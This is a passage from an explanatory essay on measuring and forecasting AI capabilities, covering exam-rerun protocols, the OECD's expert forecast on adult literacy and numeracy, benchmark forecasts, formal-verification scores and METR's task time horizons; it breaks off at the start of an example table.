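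An average score can hide the fact that models have little room left to improve on some questions. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) includes a test of successive models on game theory assignments, with ten answers to each question. Scores on the easy questions were already near the maximum, while scores on the medium and hard ones were still rising. At Illinois, ChatGPT had only 2.6 points left to gain on the machine-marked part of the final exam, but its project code scored 58.5 percent, so rerunning the projects would be most informative today.

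The remedy is to replace questions that every model gets right with harder ones, keep the anchors that still separate models, and link the two exam papers through the previous release. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an automated version. When the existing questions become too easy for a model, the software searches for new ones that the model passes about half the time and uses a panel of other models to place them on the old scale.

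### A protocol for one afternoon per release

The preparation takes longer than an afternoon, but the lecturer does it only once. Choose 20 questions that cover the main topics and that current models get right about half the time. Fifteen should have answers that software can check, and five should need written reasoning. Keep all of them off the internet, write a variant of each, and save the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts in a script. Write the marking scheme, mark a first set of answers, and choose an open-weight model as the control. Then, for each new release:

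1. Run the control five times on the 15 machine-marked questions. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, its score should stay within about 10 points of last time. If it doesn't, find the cause before testing anything else.
2. Run the new model five times on all 20 questions, through a connection that keeps no memory of earlier conversations and whose provider doesn't train on the questions. Record the exact version and the date.
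3. Let the software mark 75 of the 100 answers. Remove the names from the other 25, shuffle them with ten old answers, and mark all 35 by hand, one question at a time. At three minutes each, this takes an hour and three-quarters.
4. Compare the marks on the ten old answers with the marks they got before. If they have drifted, re-mark enough earlier answers to correct for it.
5. Work out the change on each question since the last release, then the average change and its standard error. After the fourth or fifth release, fit a line through all the scores. Treat the 100 answers as 20 questions when calculating how far the result applies to the rest of the course.
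6. Run the variants once. If the gap between originals and variants has widened since the last release, treat the originals as leaked and replace them.
7. Retire any question that two releases in a row have answered correctly in all five runs. Write a harder replacement and run the current model on it the same day. Companies withdraw old models, as one did in the middle of Sunkavalli's study, and after that nobody can link the new paper to the old one through that model.

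## The OECD's expert forecast for 2026

Rerunning an examination measures progress that AI has already made, but planning several years ahead requires a forecast. One way to get one is to ask people who build AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, did this in 2016 and 2021. It asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in the OECD's own test of adults' reading and everyday mathematics at the time, and whether it would be able to by 2026.

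The test is part of the Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after the programme that runs it. About 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 took part in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The literacy questions use texts such as job advertisements, web pages and emails, and the numeracy questions use budgets, tables, graphs, maps and pictures. Most jobs require the skills PIAAC measures, although it is not a professional examination. The OECD later tried the same method on licensing tasks.

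### How the experts rated the questions

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes the 2021 round. Eleven computer scientists, six of whom had also taken part in 2016, rated how confident they were that AI could answer each of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. They could choose 0 percent ("No, AI cannot do it"), 25, 50 ("Maybe"), 75 or 100 percent, or "Don't know". They had to consider only existing techniques, but could imagine a research team spending up to a year and $1 million adapting them. One system had to handle all the literacy questions and another all the numeracy questions.

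The panel used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings independently, see how the group rated, and then rate again. The experts had two weeks to give their first ratings, then discussed them online for four hours. Ratings in Angoff panels usually converge after the discussion, but none of the 11 experts changed any of theirs.

The task was also close to the Angoff method, but the OECD used a majority vote on each question instead of averaging the judges' estimates. It counted ratings of 0 and 25 percent as "no" and ratings of 75 and 100 percent as "yes", and left out "maybe" and "don't know". If more than half of the remaining experts said yes, the question counted as one AI could answer. The OECD excluded questions without a majority either way. The table shows the percentage of questions AI could answer by this rule, with the average adult's expected literacy score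 for comparison.

| Difficulty of question | Literacy, 2016 | Literacy, 2021 | Average adult, literacy | Numeracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100 | 100 | 90 | 67 |
| Level 2 | 71 | 93 | 68 | 75 |
| Level 3 | 48 | 68 | 43 | 63 |
| Level 4 and above | 20 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| **Whole test** | **55** | **80** | **50** | **66** |

The 80 percent figure for literacy is 43 of the 54 questions that produced a majority, and the numeracy figure is 35 of 53. Counting each "maybe" as half a yes and giving less weight to less confident ratings would raise the figures to 83 percent for literacy and 73 percent for numeracy.

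The 25-point rise in literacy is fairly convincing. Large language models such as GPT and BERT appeared in 2018, between the two rounds, and greatly improved the processing of text. Among the six experts who took part in both rounds, the rise was even larger, from 48 to 85 percent, so a change of panel doesn't explain it.

A vote can greatly magnify a small difference of opinion, though. Suppose that on every question six experts choose 75 percent and five choose 25 percent. Their average confidence is

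(6 × 75 + 5 × 25) / 11 ≈ 52 percent,

but the majority rule gives AI a score of 100 percent. If one expert switches sides, the average falls to 48 percent and AI's score falls to zero. Real panels don't vote the same way on every question, so the effect is usually smaller, but the OECD acknowledges that a single vote often decided the result in numeracy.

### Narrow and general systems

The experts were divided on numeracy. Of the 15 judges, including four specialists whom the OECD added later, five thought AI could answer at most about a fifth of the questions, and four thought it could answer at least about four-fifths. A two-thirds majority of those who took a side agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions.

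The experts disagreed mainly about what kind of system they were rating. One question showed a salesperson's travel log and asked how much she should be reimbursed for her last trip. This required multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts gave a high rating because they reasoned that developers could train a system on enough similar tables to solve it. Others accepted this but gave a low rating because they doubted that anybody could build one system that also handled the maps, graphs and pictures in the other questions. The instructions asked for a single system, but some experts treated each question as a separate engineering problem.

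The OECD then recruited the four specialists in mathematical reasoning and gave them clearer instructions, with nine sample questions. They understood the task in the same way, yet their ratings still ranged from mostly negative to mostly positive. This time the ratings differed because the specialists treated the year of preparation differently. Research was moving so fast by September 2022 that three of them expected a team to succeed within the year. The fourth also thought that AI would probably get there within a year, but he rated the techniques as they stood and gave low marks.

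This ambiguity also produced an implausible trend. The numeracy score was 14 points lower in 2021 than in 2016, although nobody believed that AI had become worse at mathematics. In 2016, Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing, judged that AI could answer 70 percent of the questions. In 2021 he lowered his estimate to 2 percent, explaining that he had imagined a much more general system the second time. Four of the other five returning experts raised their ratings.

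The questions also caused problems because PIAAC, like the bar exam, assumes that test-takers have certain human abilities. One numeracy question required counting bottles in a picture. Most adults find it easy, but the experts in 2016 gave AI their lowest rating on it because packaging hid parts of the bottles. A wrong answer would have been evidence of a weakness in vision, with little bearing on numeracy. Such questions may explain why the panel expected AI to do worse on the easiest numeracy questions than on those at Level 2.

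Some of the pessimists described what was missing as a single system that would learn many kinds of task together, from both text and images, and said that such systems were still at an early stage. One optimist instead proposed a program that would sort the questions by type and pass each to a specialised system. General models that handle text and images have since become the usual approach, so these pessimists were right about the design but probably too cautious about how soon it would arrive.

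### Did AI solve both tests by 2026?

The majority of the 11 experts predicted that AI would succeed on every literacy and numeracy question in 2026. The four specialists each gave one overall rating for numeracy, and these ratings also pointed to complete success. Three members of the 2016 panel had been more cautious, expecting AI to answer 80 percent of the hardest literacy questions and 40 percent of the hardest numeracy questions in 2026.

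The OECD summarised the later forecast as AI solving "the entire literacy and numeracy tests by 2026". The votes do not support a claim that strong, because a majority can expect AI to answer each question correctly without anyone expecting a perfect score. A system with an independent 99 percent chance of answering each of the 113 questions correctly would get all of them right only about a third of the time (0.99¹¹³ ≈ 0.32).

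Nobody appears to have published a test of current models on PIAAC, so the forecast cannot be checked directly. The nearest evidence comes from school tests, especially PISA, the OECD's assessment of 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, answered 73 percent of the reading questions correctly. It solved only 35 percent of a set of mathematics tasks in the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*. The experts' caution about numeracy was therefore reasonable in 2021, and their majority figure of 66 percent may have been too high for a system that nobody had specially adapted.

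In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) tested models on 122 older PISA questions that can be answered only by looking at a picture. The best model, GPT-4o, got 71 percent right in English, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Questions about space and geometry were especially hard, with error rates of 50 to 79 percent across languages. But GPT-4o was already more than a year old when the study appeared, and leaving out text-only questions made the benchmark harder for models than an ordinary PISA test.

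Newer models did better on Japan's national school assessment. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 85 percent on multiple-choice mathematics. The best score on multiple-choice questions about the Japanese language was 80 percent. Scores on open-ended questions were much lower, but these are F1 scores, which usually measure overlap with a reference answer and are not percentages of correct answers.

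These results are all below 100 percent, but they come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they understate what the best models could do by late 2026. FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, gives a better idea of the limit. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best model could solve about 41 percent of it by the end of 2025. A model that can do that is unlikely to fail a PIAAC question because of the mathematics. The OECD's experts were therefore probably right about the reading and the calculation, and the most likely remaining failures are on questions like the one with the bottles. Running the 113 questions through a current model would take an afternoon and show whether they were right.

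Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that "human level" means little unless one knows which humans took the test. Their co-author José Hernández-Orallo was among the most pessimistic experts on the OECD's 2021 panel. The researchers had a language model estimate how the whole world's population would do on released questions from PISA and other tests, then placed each question on a logarithmic scale. If each level stands for a factor of ten, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. PIAAC's samples of adults are much better than the groups of students or online workers in many AI studies, but they come only from the participating countries. The OECD's statement that AI could outperform 90 percent of adults in literacy therefore applies only to those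 countries.

### Certification and licensing tasks

The OECD next asked experts to rate AI on tasks closer to professional work. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two pilot studies with 13 practical tasks from six occupations, taken from final examinations in German vocational training and from US certification and licensing examinations. The experts thought AI was good at basic reasoning and language, but weak at tasks that required subtle judgment or intricate physical work.

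The experts found practical tasks difficult to rate, although such tasks ought to give a clearer picture of AI at work than an abstract skill such as numeracy. They complained that the task descriptions were ambiguous and that it was hard to compare AI with human skills. Part of the problem is probably that a practical task has many steps. An expert who thinks that AI could manage nine steps out of ten has to choose between a compensatory rule, which lowers the rating slightly for the missed step, and a conjunctive rule, which counts the whole task as failed. Experts who choose differently will give different ratings even if they agree about what AI can do.

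The OECD also commissioned methods for using direct tests of AI. Experts were to select the best existing tests, group them by the ability they measure and combine the results into indicators. In June 2025, the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which has nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and vision. The scales describe what AI can do now in terms that policymakers can follow, but they do not predict scores on particular examinations.

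### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

The OECD's forecast is hard to score, but other forecasters have predicted results on tests that researchers run on every major model. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four AI benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

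Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9 to 12.7 percent, but it reached 50.3. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, and the result was 68. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether an image classifier can resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

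The forecasters had some excuse, because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Samotsvety, a respected group that Steinhardt paid separately, worked without that limit and was also surprised. The MATH score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt believed that most machine learning researchers would have done worse. He had himself found Hypermind's 2025 forecast of a little over 50 percent surprisingly high, but models reached that score in 2022.

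The size of the error depended heavily on the deadline. Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7 percent to 50 percent, and its result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The forecasters' main mistake was to expect steady progress and give almost no weight to a sudden jump.

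Forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the 2023 results fell well within his own predicted ranges and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt also examined a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records, had predicted scores for 2024. The 2024 results were not yet due, so he used the newer Metaculus forecast as a stand-in. It gave a 50 percent chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the specialists'. That chance should be near 5 percent for a well-calibrated forecaster, so both groups seemed overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

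A forecast has to specify the test setup as well as the test, because people can disagree about which results count even on a well-defined benchmark. The official MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6 percent. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3 percent soon afterwards, and readers commenting on Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether it should count. One saw nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled it out. Another replied that the forecasts were meant for models without a calculator, but conceded that the question might not have said so.

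### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. The table lists the median forecasts on four of the survey's benchmarks alongside the two from 2021. Errors are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low. All other figures are percentages.

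| Benchmark | Date forecast | Score at the start | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 | −37.6 |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 44 | 57.1 | 68 | −10.9 |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 2 | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | End of 2025 | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 |
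| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 35 | 62 | 82 | −20.0 |

A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of machine learning research tasks and uses a different scale. The forecast of 1.1 almost exactly matched the actual score of 1.13.

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters who knew about it had much less further progress to predict. On Cybench, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might alarm regulators and the public.

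The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Someone can therefore predict a model's examination score correctly and still be badly wrong about how many people will use the model or worry about it.

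### Direction and size of the errors

Of the nine benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2025, five were clearly too low, two were close and two were too high. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI, but the sample is small and the results aren't independent, because one new technique can raise several scores at once. Steinhardt's first forecasters were mostly generalists, while most of the 2025 group had worked or studied in AI, and half of that group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The smaller errors in 2025 may be due to better-informed forecasters, longer records to extrapolate from, or luck.

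Adding a fixed number of points to every forecast to correct for pessimism would not work well. Adding 20 points would have corrected the Cybench forecast but raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast to 108 percent, which is impossible. Forecasts closer to 100 percent also have less room to be too low. A forecast of 12.7 percent can be too low by as much as 87 points, but the OECD's forecast of 100 percent could not be too low at all.

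An error in points can also mislead someone who needs to know when a model will reach a pass mark. Missing by 38 points on MATH meant being three years late, but near the ceiling a few points may take just as long. Experts should therefore also give the date by which they expect a model to pass, with a range wide enough to allow for a jump like Minerva's. (Extrapolating from measured scores is a separate method with its own errors.)

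An examiner who repeated the OECD's exercise could avoid its worst problems with little extra work. The examiner would first run a current model on the questions, so that the experts don't have to guess what AI can already do. The experts would then forecast the results of one clearly described kind of system, with a fixed budget and deadline. They would give a probability for each question, and the examiner would add these up, as in the Angoff method, instead of taking a vote. The examiner would keep each expert's dated forecast, score it later, and give more weight next time to the experts who had been right.

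## Projecting scores from verification benchmarks and task length

A forecaster can extend the trend in models' past scores instead of asking experts. The arithmetic is easy, but the forecast depends on the choice of curve, especially when scores are close to 100 percent. Program verification is a good example because models have gone from mediocre to nearly perfect scores on some of its tests within about two years.

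### From 68 to 96 percent in Dafny

Verifying a program means proving that its code meets a formal specification. Dafny is a programming language designed for this. The programmer writes *preconditions*, which must hold before a piece of code runs, and *postconditions*, which must hold afterwards. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the postconditions will hold if the preconditions did. It usually needs hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. DafnyBench tests whether a model can supply the hints missing from 782 programs.

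Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, report that success on this test rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 96 percent just over a year later. To project the score after another interval of the same length, a straight line adds another 28 points:

96 + (96 − 68) = 124 percent,

which is impossible. The usual remedy is to work with the *odds* of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.68 / 0.32 ≈ 2.1 to 0.96 / 0.04 = 24, or by a factor of about 11.3. Multiplying by that factor again gives odds of about 271 to 1:

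271 / (271 + 1) ≈ 99.6 percent.

This is the same as drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the odds, or *log-odds*. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the projected score can approach 100 percent but never pass it. The method also suits the Rasch model, where a steady rise in ability produces a straight line in log-odds.

The second answer is at least possible, but two results cannot show that it is right, because a straight line and a log-odds curve can both pass exactly through any two points. A third result would help. A model tested halfway through the interval would score 82 percent on the straight line and about 88 percent on the log-odds curve, and with 782 programs, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Even then, the forecaster would be assuming that progress continues at the same rate and that every program can be verified. If 2 percent of the programs contained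 mistakes that made a proof impossible, scores could not rise above 98 percent, whichever curve was used.

The two scores also measure different things. The 68 percent is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus. The 96 percent is the share of programs that at least one of several models solved, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89 percent. With 89 as the second point instead of 96, the straight line gives 110 percent, and the log-odds curve gives about 96.9 percent instead of 99.6. On 782 programs, that means about 25 failures instead of three.

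### Verified code, annotations and proofs

DafnyBench gives the model finished code. Bursuc and colleagues' own benchmark is harder because it gives the model only a formal specification, from which the model must write both the code and the proof. They call this task *vericoding*. They tested nine models in three languages: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Verus checks programs written in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Lean is a proof assistant that requires the model to spell out much more of the argument. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

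| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the last column. An engineer using only one model would have got the scores in the middle column, which are 9 to 15 points lower. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did badly in Lean because their training had concentrated on mathematical theorems, and in Verus because the language is newer and requires proofs about details such as numbers too large for the computer's memory format. The Dafny trend alone would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting scores in the other two languages.

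The models in that study date from 2025. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 110 small Dafny programs averaging about 23 lines of code. The researchers removed every precondition, postcondition and hint, leaving the code, an English description and some test cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working side by side, produced annotations that passed the verifier for 108 of the programs, or 98.2 percent, within eight attempts.

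Much of that score depends on the test setup. The two models solved 94.5 percent in five attempts when they could see the verifier's error messages, but 57.3 percent when they could not. GPT-4, from 2023, gained much less from the messages and reached 34.5 percent after ten attempts, so much of the improvement since then seems to be in learning from feedback.

Faria and colleagues also estimated what makes a program hard by regressing the log-odds of success on three measures: its lines of code, its lines of annotation, and its number of *proof helpers*, extra steps that the verifier needs to complete an argument. The coefficient for proof helpers was −0.5825, so each one multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.5825 ≈ 0.56, while each extra line of code multiplies them by 0.93. For the two programs that both models failed, the human solutions used four and ten auxiliary theorems. A projection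 for larger programs should therefore depend less on their length than on how much of the proof the verifier cannot find by itself.

Models have already reached the maximum score on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of pure proof-writing. It has 100 problems in advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, each stated formally in Lean, and the model must write a proof that Lean accepts. As of October 29, 2026, four entries had scored 100 percent: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence. Four more models had scored 99 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, had scored 26 percent.

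AlephProver's result depended on its budget. In its first run, with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, it scored 99 percent. Its makers asked for a second run with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and it solved the remaining problem for $113. At the other end of the table, DeepSeek V4 scored 16 percent because it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting a proof. Nearly all the proofs it did submit were correct.

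A forecaster cannot project a log-odds trend from a score of 100 percent, because the odds are 100 to 0 and their logarithm is infinite. Scores just below 100 percent are not much better, because going from 98 to 99 correct answers out of 100 doubles the odds. One lucky problem can then change the slope of the trend as much as 17 problems would in the middle of the scale. A forecaster should treat a perfect score as a lower limit on ability. The Wilson interval for 100 out of 100 extends down to a true success rate of about 96 percent on similar problems.

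### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Neither ProofBench nor the vericoding tests require the model to decide what to prove. Experts in Lean wrote and reviewed ProofBench's formal statements, and Bursuc and colleagues deliberately excluded writing specifications from their tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) similarly groups the field's benchmarks by what the model must write. Some require only missing annotations, others require code and proof, and a few, such as VERINA, also require the specification.

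The difference matters because the software can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement describes what somebody wanted. Suppose an engineer wants a function that sorts a list and writes the postcondition "each item in the result is at least as large as the one before". A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so it can be proved correct even though it is useless. The specification should also have required the result to contain the same items as the original list.

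Models and people both make such mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. In one of Faria and colleagues' cases, the English description asked for the position of a value in a list, but the model wrote a postcondition that required the *first* position. The code happened to return the first position, so the verifier accepted the postcondition despite the added requirement.

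Faria and colleagues caught this with a negative test, a statement that should fail if the specification is right. Across all 110 programs, 106 of the models' specifications were logically equivalent to the experts'. So models can already write good specifications for small textbook functions when given an English description and test cases. But on SysMoBench's real systems, conformance averaged only 46 percent in May 2026.

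By late 2026, the best models scored near 100 percent on proving given statements, while the latest published scores for writing specifications of real systems were still in the middle of the scale. A projection from the proof scores would have put specification-writing near 100 percent too. Better proving helps indirectly, since an agent can use failed proofs to find mistakes in its specification, but measuring how fast specification-writing is improving requires a series of scores on specification tasks.

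### METR's time horizon, step by step

Models reach the top of each of these benchmarks within only a few years. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to avoid this problem by measuring the length of tasks instead of the percentage correct. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. It does not measure how long the model takes, which is often several times less.

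METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate.
2. Each AI model makes six independent attempts at every task, with tools and a limit on time and text. Software scores the attempts, and staff review any that look like cheating.
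3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the *doubling time*, the number of days in which the horizon doubles.

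The curve in the third step is the same log-odds line as before, with task length in place of the date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, α the model's general ability and β the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task length lowers the log-odds by β. At 50 percent the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α / β.

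METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and found that how long a task takes humans predicted AI success well. It also found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longest horizon was then about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The table gives the newer estimates.

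| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The widening intervals show that this measure has a ceiling too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

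It released a new version in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

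### Requiring 80 percent success

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for most professional purposes, and retrying helps less than that figure suggests. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its 50 percent time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can't fix the consistent failures by running the model again.

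Raising the requirement to 80 percent shortens the horizon a great deal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a risk report that METR published in May 2026, which put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and about 1.5 hours for 80 percent. The ratio of eight is three doublings, and the log-odds of 80 percent are log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, so β = 1.39 / 3 ≈ 0.46. The formula then gives the chance of success at other lengths:

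| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |

The first two rows are only illustrative, because they assume the curve keeps its shape far from the data. For this reason, METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. But the table does show how quickly the horizon shrinks when few errors are acceptable.

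The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 mainly delays when a model reaches a given task length. An eightfold gap is three doublings, or about 13 months at the rate since 2023.

### When would a model complete a four-hour task?

Suppose a professional body sets a four-hour practical task and wants to know when a model will be able to do it. Models have already passed that length at 50 percent success, so the forecast can be compared with what happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Reaching four hours takes two doublings, or 392 days at METR's original rate of 196 days per doubling, which gives a forecast of March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours in November 2025, about four months earlier than forecast.

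At 80 percent, start from the 1.5 hours in METR's report, which covered the period to March 16, 2026. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.42.

METR has published three doubling times, which differ in the period they cover:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Days needed | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 277 | December 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 185 | September 2026 |
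| Since 2024 | 89 days | 126 | July 2026 |

The starting point is also uncertain. Metavert gives a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the 80 percent horizon. At 131 days per doubling, the projected date is January 2027 with the lower figure and about the beginning of June 2026 with the higher one, a wider range than the table's. The November results suggest that the projection was roughly right. GPT-6 Astra's 80 percent horizon would be between four and ten hours if its 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours and the 80 percent horizon is four to ten times shorter, as it was for earlier models.

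All these dates are for software tasks of the kind METR uses. If the horizon on the profession's tasks were ten times shorter, the forecaster would have to add log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. At 131 days each, these would add 435 days and move the September date to November 2027. Estimating this ratio deserves more effort than choosing a doubling time. The professional body can estimate it by giving a dozen of its own tasks, of different lengths, to both people and a current model.

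The projection also depends on whose working time the four hours measure. METR's times come from people who are new to the project, and a newcomer might need 12 hours for a task that takes an experienced employee four. METR would then count it as a 12-hour task, which makes the projected date another 1.6 doublings later.

### Task selection and the changing growth rate

The choice of tasks can change the trend as well as the level. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets shared many tasks. METR replied that the new estimates mostly lay within the old confidence intervals and that the new set was better. But it acknowledged that it had added tasks without a strict selection rule and that the measured quantity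 had changed slightly, which seems to concede most of the objection that the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task directly from the models' results. They found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR assumes, for most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a line through models from both ranges is treating these unequal improvements as equal.

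This criticism has a limited effect, because Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted a rescaled estimate of each model's ability instead of its horizon, the chart was almost identical to METR's. They also found that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. But it predicted success poorly when METR tried the method on questions about videos, and another group found that it also did so across a broad range of economically useful work.

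The growth rate is harder to defend as a basis for long forecasts because it has kept changing. In one year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 if it doubled every 196 days, 6.9 if it doubled every 131 days, and 17 if it doubled every 89 days. Over two years, the factors would be 13, 48 and about 300. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was a working week, which is about her 80th percentile, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

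METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the data don't yet show growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different predictions of where it levels off. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but growth could still slow. A forecast for more than a year ahead should include at least the slowest and fastest measured growth rates.

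### Joining tests that have reached their ceiling

METR extends its scale by adding longer tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead combines many benchmarks and doesn't need data on how long tasks take people. It uses item response theory to estimate a difficulty for each benchmark rather than each question. When models reach the ceiling of an old benchmark, the index can rely on newer ones, provided that some models have scores on both.

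In this simplified example with invented scores, both tests follow the Rasch formula, and the old test's difficulty is set to zero.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability on the common scale |
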